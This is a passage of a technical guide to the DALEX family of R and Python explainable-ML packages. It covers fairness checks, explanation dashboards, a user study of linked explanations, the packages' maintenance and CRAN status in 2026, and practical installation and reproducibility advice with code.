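Wiśniewski and Biecek tested three models on a German credit dataset, with men as the privileged group. A logistic regression passed four of the five fairness measures but failed predictive equality, because its false positive rate was lower for women. Another logistic regression, which used fewer variables but included sex, passed three. A random forest passed all five. However, the researchers measured fairness on the training data, where a forest often predicts almost perfectly for everyone, so the forest's result is weak evidence about new applicants. The researchers themselves advise checking fairness on a separate test set.

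### What a pass leaves open

A model usually cannot satisfy every measure when the groups have different rates of favourable outcomes. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would repay a loan, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both. It then approves 50 men, of whom 40 repay, and 32 women, of whom 16 repay. The model passes on equal opportunity, predictive equality and accuracy, but fails on statistical parity (0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64) and predictive parity (0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625).

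In the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score that Rudin criticises, the news organisation ProPublica wanted equal error rates for innocent defendants of every race, while Northpointe, the company that developed the score, wanted a high score to be equally reliable for every race. An analyst should therefore decide which measures matter before running the check, rather than just count passes out of five, which treats all the measures as equally important.

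When a group is small, the outcome for one person can change whether the model passes. If the true positive rate is 0.80 for men and the data include only 20 women who would repay, approving 12 of them gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails, and approving 13 gives 0.81, which passes.

The check also covers only the groups the user supplies. A model can pass for sex and for age but still treat young women badly. Testing combined groups can reveal this, and Baniecki and colleagues do so in their dalex example with groups such as "female_young". A model that passes may still give similar individuals different decisions. If the recorded outcomes are themselves biased, a model that reproduces them can pass on several measures.

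A failure is not proof of discrimination either. Some differences are justified, for instance when a heart treatment works better for one sex.

fairmodels includes five methods for reducing the differences. Three change the training data, for example by giving more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than expected. The other two change the decisions, either by reversing uncertain predictions near the cutoff or by setting a separate cutoff for each group. Separate cutoffs can give two similar people different outcomes because of their group, and improving one measure may worsen another or reduce accuracy. The full check is therefore worth repeating afterwards.

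### Three ways to present the results

Three tools collect these checks and the explanations from the previous section into something other people can read.

| | modelDown | modelStudio | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A static website with tabs | One interactive web page | A session in an online dashboard |
| Made with | R | R, including for models from Python | arenar in R or `dalex.Arena` in Python |
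| Calculated in advance | Everything | Everything | Everything in static mode; charts on demand in live mode |
| Models compared | Several | One per page | Several |
| Single cases explained | None | Those chosen beforehand | Those added beforehand; in live mode, also edited versions |
| Reader needs | A browser | A browser | A browser, the dashboard site, and a data file or running server |

modelDown suits a permanent record of a comparison between models. Romaszko, Tatarynowicz and colleagues (2019), in *modelDown*, describe tabs for residuals, performance, variable importance and average responses. A further tab, called drifter, compares a pair of explainers to show whether the data or the model's behaviour has changed. The package also saves the results and explainers, so a colleague can load them into R later.

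modelStudio suits sending one model to someone who doesn't program. A single call, `modelStudio(explainer)`, makes the page, and clicking a variable in one chart updates the others. It also accepts dalex explainers loaded from Python, as ModelOriented, the group's GitHub organisation, shows on the package's website.

Arena is best for choosing between several models or answering new questions during a meeting. In R, the analyst creates an empty arena and adds models and cases to it:

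```r
library(arenar)

arena <- create_arena(live = TRUE)
arena <- push_model(arena, exp_forest)
arena <- push_observations(arena, exp_forest$data[1:3, ])
run_server(arena)
```

Each model needs its own label. In live mode, R has to keep running, and by default the server accepts connections only from the same computer. With `live = FALSE`, arenar calculates all the charts in advance and stores them in a file. The Python class also has both modes, according to the reference page *Package dalex*.

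### Common problems with dashboards

**Calculation time.** According to the manual by Baniecki and Biecek (2023), *Interactive Studio for Explanatory Model Analysis*, modelStudio uses 900 rows and 10 orders for Shapley values by default. With 50 variables, this takes roughly 10 × 50 × 900 = 450,000 predictions per case, or 45 million for 100 cases. Reducing `N` (rows) and `B` (repetitions) saves time but makes the results less precise. The analyst can also run the calculations on several processor cores with `parallel = TRUE`, or start with a few cases and add more later with `ms_update_observations()`.

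A static Arena file can get large because it stores a curve for every combination of model, case and variable. Three models, 100 cases and 10 numerical variables produce 303,000 points for ceteris paribus profiles alone, at the default of 101 points per curve. Including only a small selection of cases keeps the file manageable.

**Unhelpful cases.** If the user selects no cases, modelStudio picks three, spread evenly by prediction, as Baniecki (2023), in *modelStudio*, explains. The page then shows the lowest, a middle and the highest prediction, and all three may be correct. To look for faults, it is better to include the cases with the largest errors:

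```r
library(modelStudio)

worst <- order(-abs(exp_forest$residuals))[1:3]

modelStudio(exp_forest,
            new_observation   = exp_forest$data[worst, ],
            new_observation_y = exp_forest$y[worst],
            eda = FALSE, telemetry = FALSE)
```

By default, modelStudio charts the data and stores it in the page it generates, so anyone who receives the file also receives the data. Setting `eda = FALSE` prevents this, but the page still shows the values of the explained cases. The page also collects usage information, such as calculation time and package version, unless the analyst sets `telemetry = FALSE`.

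In arenar, `upload_arena()` puts the data file on GitHub Gist, a file-sharing service, where anyone with the link can read it. `save_arena()` writes the file to the analyst's disk.

The official example *arena intro titanic* leaves the target, survival, among the inputs, so anyone who copies the code repeats the mistake.

### Do linked explanations help?

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) make the case for interactive dashboards in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*. They argue that any single explanation shows only one side of a model and can mislead. Each answer also raises a new question, so a good tool should make the next chart easy to reach. Their "grammar" is a set of rules for which kinds of chart can usefully follow one another.

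In one example, a model values the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo at 38 million euros. Attributions show that his age lowers this figure, and a ceteris paribus profile then shows that his predicted value varies more than threefold with age. Unlike the attributions, a histogram shows that few players in the data are as old as he is, so the model may be unreliable for players like him.

Baniecki and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people. The model was a random forest that used 12 variables to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients with COVID-19. Each participant saw 12 patients, six of whom the model had misclassified, and judged whether each classification was correct. They answered three times for each patient, as more explanations appeared on the screen. Participants could see charts of the model's overall behaviour throughout.

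| Explanations on screen | Correct answers | "Definitely" yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Break-down attributions | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| Also a ceteris paribus profile of the top variable | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| Also Shapley values and a second profile | 65.8% | 35.3% |

The rise in correct answers from the first screen to the last was statistically significant. Most of the rise came from the first added profile, and the last two charts added only 2.2 percentage points. For reports to other people, this result favours a short sequence of well-chosen charts over a full dashboard.

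Part of the improvement came from fewer "I don't know" answers, which counted as not correct. Their share fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. The share of wrong answers fell less, from 35% to 29%.

More charts sometimes made participants' answers less accurate. For one patient, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 53% with the first profile and then fell to 33%. For another, only 7% of answers were correct on the second screen, although 43% were "definitely" yes or no. Of the 21 participants who commented on possible problems, 15 mentioned the mental effort of reading so many explanations.

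The study has important limits:

- Nobody used an interactive dashboard. Participants saw fixed screens, so the study tests extra explanations and not interactivity.
- Everyone saw the screens in the same order, with no comparison group. Some of the gain may come from thinking about the same patient three times.
- Three experts helped to choose the patients. The researchers kept those on which the experts agreed most after seeing all the explanations, which may favour the last screen.
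- Half of the predictions were wrong, compared with about a tenth in the full dataset.
- The researchers describe the participants as machine learning experts, but 17 of the 31 people who completed the questionnaire were third-year undergraduates. (The analysis left out one person, who answered "I don't know" every time.)

Studies by other teams have had mixed results. Baniecki and colleagues cite a 2021 fraud-detection study by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, who showed people the data, then the model's prediction, then an explanation, and concluded that explanations improved accuracy. They also cite work by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), who found that too much information can hinder people and that people struggle to spot a model's mistakes. The overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues found among data scientists is another reason for caution. People in the kidney study also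 became more confident, but they were still wrong or undecided about a third of the time.

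## Which packages are maintained and who uses them

DALEX, DALEXtra and the Python package dalex all had new releases in 2026. Most of the other DrWhy.AI packages were last updated in 2023 or earlier, and in October 2026 CRAN removed arenar, the R package for the Arena dashboard.

CRAN tests each package on 13 or 14 combinations of operating system and R version. Each test ends in OK, NOTE (a minor fault), WARNING or ERROR. Most of the figures below come from R Observatory, a site where J. J. Balamuta tracks R packages, and from CRAN's listings. They date from 2026, mostly from October.

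| Package | Latest release | Maintainer | CRAN status | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALEX 2.5.4 | 15 July 2026 | Biecek | 13 OK | 108,900 a year |
| dalex 1.8.0 (Python) | 20 January 2026 | Biecek, Baniecki | Not an R package | 37,300 in 30 days |
| DALEXtra 2.3.1 | 14 January 2026 | Maksymiuk | Listed in July | 2,600 in 30 days |
| iBreakDown 2.1.2 | 1 December 2023 | Biecek | 12 OK, 2 NOTE | 104,300 a year |
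| auditor 1.3.5 | 30 October 2023 | Gosiewska | Listed in November | 1,400 in 30 days |
| modelStudio 3.1.2 | 21 February 2023 | Baniecki | 13 OK | 6,300 a year |
| ingredients 2.3.0 | 15 January 2023 | Biecek | 11 OK, 2 NOTE | 95,700 a year |
| arenar 0.2.0 | 1 October 2020 | Piątyszek | Removed 12 October 2026 | 3,200 a year |
| vivo 0.2.1 | 7 September 2020 | Kozak | Listed in July | – |
| modelDown 1.1 | 15 April 2020 | Romaszko | 13 NOTE in July, since then probably removed | 3,200 a year |
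| drifter 0.2.1 | 31 May 2019 | Biecek | 11 OK, 2 NOTE | 3,000 a year |

### A maintained core that rests on older packages

Baniecki and colleagues released eight versions of DALEX in 2019 and eight more in 2020. Releases then slowed, and none came out between January 2023 and July 2025. Three have come out since.

DALEX relies on the ingredients and iBreakDown packages for most of its calculations, so an analyst who installs its July 2026 version still runs code from 2023. If CRAN removed either package, DALEX would fail its checks until someone fixed the dependency.

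For now this risk looks small. R Observatory lists two NOTEs for *ingredients*, both only about how the package description cites a preprint, and it lists the same problem for *iBreakDown*. Biecek maintains all three packages, so he could make a repair without waiting for another maintainer. But development of *ingredients* has stopped. Its repository has had no activity since March 2023, and it contains a version 2.3.1 that has not been released on CRAN.

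DALEX's dependence on ingredients also affects results. Version 2.3.0 of ingredients began to treat integer variables as categories, which changed the output of `predict_profile()` and `model_profile()` in DALEX. Two analysts with the same version of DALEX can therefore get different charts from the same model if their versions of ingredients differ, so the DALEX version alone isn't enough to reproduce a profile.

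Fixing one package can also fix others. On 11 July 2026, modelStudio had errors on two of CRAN's test systems. By 18 July its status was OK on all 13, although Baniecki had not released a new version. DALEX 2.5.4, released on 15 July, probably fixed the problem, but the timing is the only evidence.

### The removal of arenar and modelDown

CRAN said it removed arenar because "issues were not corrected despite reminders", according to R Observatory's *arenar* record. The package had NOTEs on every test system and, twice in 2026, a brief ERROR on one of them. It had not had a release in six years. R Observatory's *Archived packages* list shows that CRAN removed dozens of other packages on the same day for the same reason, so the decision was not specific to DrWhy.AI.

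Romaszko and colleagues published modelDown in June 2019, and CRAN removed it on 3 April 2020 because of errors in example code that the routine checks skip. In that morning's check results (CRAN, 2020), the package passed on most systems but had an error on Solaris, which few R users run. It returned to CRAN 12 days later with version 1.1, its last release.

In 2026 CRAN told modelDown's maintainer to fix the remaining problems by 31 July. These were probably small. When the R Project checked the package with a development version of R from December 2025, all its tests passed and the check produced two NOTEs. One is about six packages that modelDown declares but never formally imports, and the other is about the formatting of four lines in a help file.

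The deadline passed without a new release of modelDown, by Romaszko and colleagues. A copy of its CRAN page saved on 2 September still showed the expired date. But modelDown needs drifter, and by late October R Observatory listed no packages that depend on drifter. modelDown was also on a July list of packages that import Biecek and colleagues' DALEX, but not on a list from about November. CRAN has therefore almost certainly removed modelDown, perhaps in the same batch as arenar.

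Removal from CRAN is common and often temporary. In the last quarter of 2025, CRAN archived 594 packages and restored 158 (Hornik, Ligges and Zeileis, 2025, *Changes on CRAN*). An archived package remains available as source code, but `install.packages("arenar")` no longer works with the usual settings. Users can install arenar from GitHub with `remotes::install_github("ModelOriented/arenar")`. The group's own package repository has also offered modelDown, by Romaszko and colleagues.

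Age alone does not explain which packages CRAN removes. drifter is older than arenar and modelDown and has had only one release, yet it passes nearly all its checks. Its maintainer, Biecek, is still active on CRAN, whereas arenar's maintainer was last recorded as active there in February 2023, according to R Observatory's *Piotr Piątyszek* page. A recent release by a package's maintainer, even of a different package, is easy to check and is a better sign of upkeep than the age of the code.

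### What upkeep consists of

The changelog for dalex 1.8.0 shows what it takes to keep such a package usable. Baniecki and colleagues list five changes, none of which adds an explanation method:

- They replaced `pkg_resources`, an outdated Python component that had started to break dalex.
- They adapted the charts to version 6 of the plotting library plotly, which had renamed some settings (`titlefont` became `title_font`).
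- They blocked version 3 of pandas, the standard library for tables, because it changes functions that dalex uses.
- They dropped the optional package ppscore from the full installation, because it works only with versions of pandas below 2.
- They raised the minimum Python version to 3.9 and added Python 3.13 to the automatic tests.

Every change was made to accommodate other people's software. Plotly 6 alone required two releases. Version 1.7.2, released in February 2025, used an outside contributor's fix to block plotly 6 as a stopgap, and users waited 11 months for a version that worked with it. An unmaintained package doesn't get even a stopgap, so it breaks when one of its dependencies changes in an incompatible way.

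Some older changes to dalex matter when checking published work. Until version 0.2.1, in August 2020, dalex calculated Shapley contributions and accumulated local effects incorrectly. A study that used an earlier version is worth rerunning before anyone relies on its attributions. Version 1.1.0 changed the random numbers in parallel calculations, so later versions cannot exactly reproduce earlier parallel results. Version 1.4.0 changed how dalex calculates AUC.

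### Who does the work

A few people do most of the maintenance. Biecek maintains ten packages on CRAN, and seven of them are DALEX or related packages, according to R Observatory's *Przemyslaw Biecek* page. Baniecki maintains modelStudio and co-authored seven other packages, according to R Observatory's *Hubert Baniecki* page. He also works on the Python code. R-universe, a service that builds R packages from their repositories, lists a change he made to that code on the day of the 1.8.0 release.

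Piotr Piątyszek built dalex's Arena module and Jakub Wiśniewski built its fairness module, according to the package's changelog. Szymon Maksymiuk maintains DALEXtra (Maksymiuk, Biecek and Baniecki, 2026), Alicja Gosiewska maintains auditor (Gosiewska and Biecek), and Anna Kozak still maintains vivo (Kozak and Biecek, 2020). A grant from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) paid for part of the work on modelDown.

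Some packages may have stopped getting releases because students graduated and grants ended, but release records do not show why a person stopped. The same records show that the family depends heavily on Biecek, who maintains DALEX, ingredients and iBreakDown. If he stopped, all three would need a new maintainer at once.

People outside the group now do some of the work. The statistician Michael Mayer maintains kernelshap, which DALEX imports, and treeshap, a package for tree-based models that lists Biecek among its authors. All 143 CRAN checks of Mayer's 11 packages were OK in autumn 2026, according to R Observatory's *Michael Mayer* page.

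### How many people use the packages

DALEX gets about 300 downloads a day from CRAN. Its closest rival in R, iml, offers many of the same methods and gets about 225, according to R Observatory's *Interpretable Machine Learning* page. Both have recently fallen by just under 30%, to averages of 217 a day for DALEX and 159 for iml in the 90 days to mid-October. Because the two fell by similar proportions, the drop doesn't suggest that users are leaving DALEX for iml. Part of it may reflect the summer holidays.

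However, downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a package. R installs ingredients and iBreakDown automatically with DALEX, which explains why the three totals are so close. Adding them would count the same installation three times. Some of the 126,700 yearly downloads that R Observatory records for *kernelshap* also come from DALEX installations, because DALEX has imported that package since July 2025.

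Automated downloads inflate the numbers too. arenar, modelDown and drifter do different jobs, and few people have had a reason to install them in recent years, yet each gets 3,000 to 3,200 downloads a year. Such similar totals suggest that servers that copy or test everything on CRAN account for roughly 3,000 of each package's yearly downloads. If so, perhaps half of modelStudio's 6,300 downloads come from people who want a dashboard. But R Observatory's main figure covers only one CRAN server, so it excludes people who download from others.

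The Python download counts are even harder to interpret because they include automatic test systems, which may reinstall a package every time they run. The package by Baniecki and colleagues has reached 1.34 million downloads, according to the counting site pepy.tech. In one recent quarter, version 1.5.0, from September 2022, had 34,300 downloads, or 27% of all downloads that quarter, while the next version, 1.6.0, had only 369. People who had merely forgotten to update would be spread over several old versions, so a few automated systems set to install version 1.5.0 probably account for most of its downloads.

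Other evidence points to real but moderate use:

- **Dependent packages.** In July 2026, 18 R packages needed DALEX in order to run, on the CRAN list for the package by Baniecki and colleagues. Fourteen came from the group itself. The other four were ASML, h3sdm, tidysdm and viralx.
- **GitHub stars.** The DALEX repository has 1,489 stars and the iml repository 503. But the DALEX repository holds both the R and the Python package, and a star costs only a click.
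- **Teaching.** The mlr3 handbook covers DALEX alongside iml, and *Tidy Modeling with R*, the main textbook for the tidymodels packages, uses DALEX in its chapter on explaining models. This may be the best evidence of the three, because the textbook writers had alternatives to choose from.

These figures don't measure whether people use the tools correctly. For example, the documentation for tidysdm, one of the few outside packages built on DALEX, contains the explainer described earlier, whose outcomes appear to be miscoded.

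### What to install now

For a new project in R, DALEX is a reasonable default, with auditor for residuals and modelStudio for a dashboard. DALEXtra is needed only for models from frameworks that DALEX does not handle directly. In Python, dalex provides most of the same features in one package.

The packages arenar, modelDown and vivo are poor choices for new work. The Python class `dalex.Arena` still provides the Arena dashboard, and modelStudio can replace modelDown if one page per model is enough. DALEX's oscillation scores serve nearly the same purpose as vivo. For monitoring data that arrive continuously, the CRAN package *datadriftR* (2025) is a newer alternative to drifter.

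For some tasks another package is better than DALEX:

| Task | Package | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for many cases, any model, in R | kernelshap, with shapviz for charts | Exact with few variables; otherwise continues until the estimated error is small |
| Shapley values for tree-based models | treeshap in R, shap in Python | Use the structure of the trees, which is much faster |
| Neural networks for images or text | shap | DALEX is mainly for tables |
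| Strength of interactions across a whole model | iml or hstats | DALEX measures interactions only for single predictions |
| Data in which some rows count more than others | flashlight | Supports case weights |

The first row matters most in practice. DALEX's default method stops after a fixed number of random orders, however much the results vary between them, whereas kernelshap keeps calculating until it reaches a set precision. An analyst who needs only Shapley values gains little from DALEX's wrapper. DALEX is more useful to someone who also needs profiles, variable importance and a comparison of several models in the same project.

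iml is a sound alternative for general use. It passes all its checks, and it has survived a change of maintainer, which DALEX has never had to do. But its last release was in February 2025, and it has 64 open issues against 29 for DALEX. Recently closed issues took a median of 30 days in iml and 6 in DALEX. These differences are too small to justify rewriting a project that already works with either package.

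Whichever package an analyst chooses, the project should record exact versions, including those of dependencies such as ingredients. In R, the package renv does this:

```r
renv::init()       # gives the project its own package library
renv::snapshot()   # writes the versions in use to renv.lock
```

A colleague can then run `renv::restore()` to install the same versions. In Python, a separate environment for each project serves the same purpose:

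```
python -m pip install "dalex==1.8.0"
python -m pip freeze > requirements.txt
```

A separate environment also avoids conflicts with other projects that need pandas 3, which dalex 1.8.0 does not accept.

Fixed versions don't protect against errors in the versions themselves, so it helps to have a test with a known answer. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ from the section on explanations works well, because its break-down attributions are easy to calculate by hand:

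```r
library(DALEX)

cases <- expand.grid(x1 = c(0, 1), x2 = c(0, 1))
f     <- function(model, newdata) newdata$x1 * newdata$x2

toy <- explain(list(), data = cases, y = cases$x1 * cases$x2,
               predict_function = f, label = "toy", verbose = FALSE)

bd <- predict_parts(toy, cases[4, ], type = "break_down",
                    order = c("x1", "x2"))
bd$contribution    # should be 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 1.00
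```

The four numbers are the mean prediction, the contributions of x₁ and x₂, and the final prediction. This test is worth running after every update, along with one saved explanation from the real model. If the toy result stays the same but the real one changes, the cause may be a new default, such as how the ingredients package treats integers, and the changelogs of the updated packages are the first place to look.
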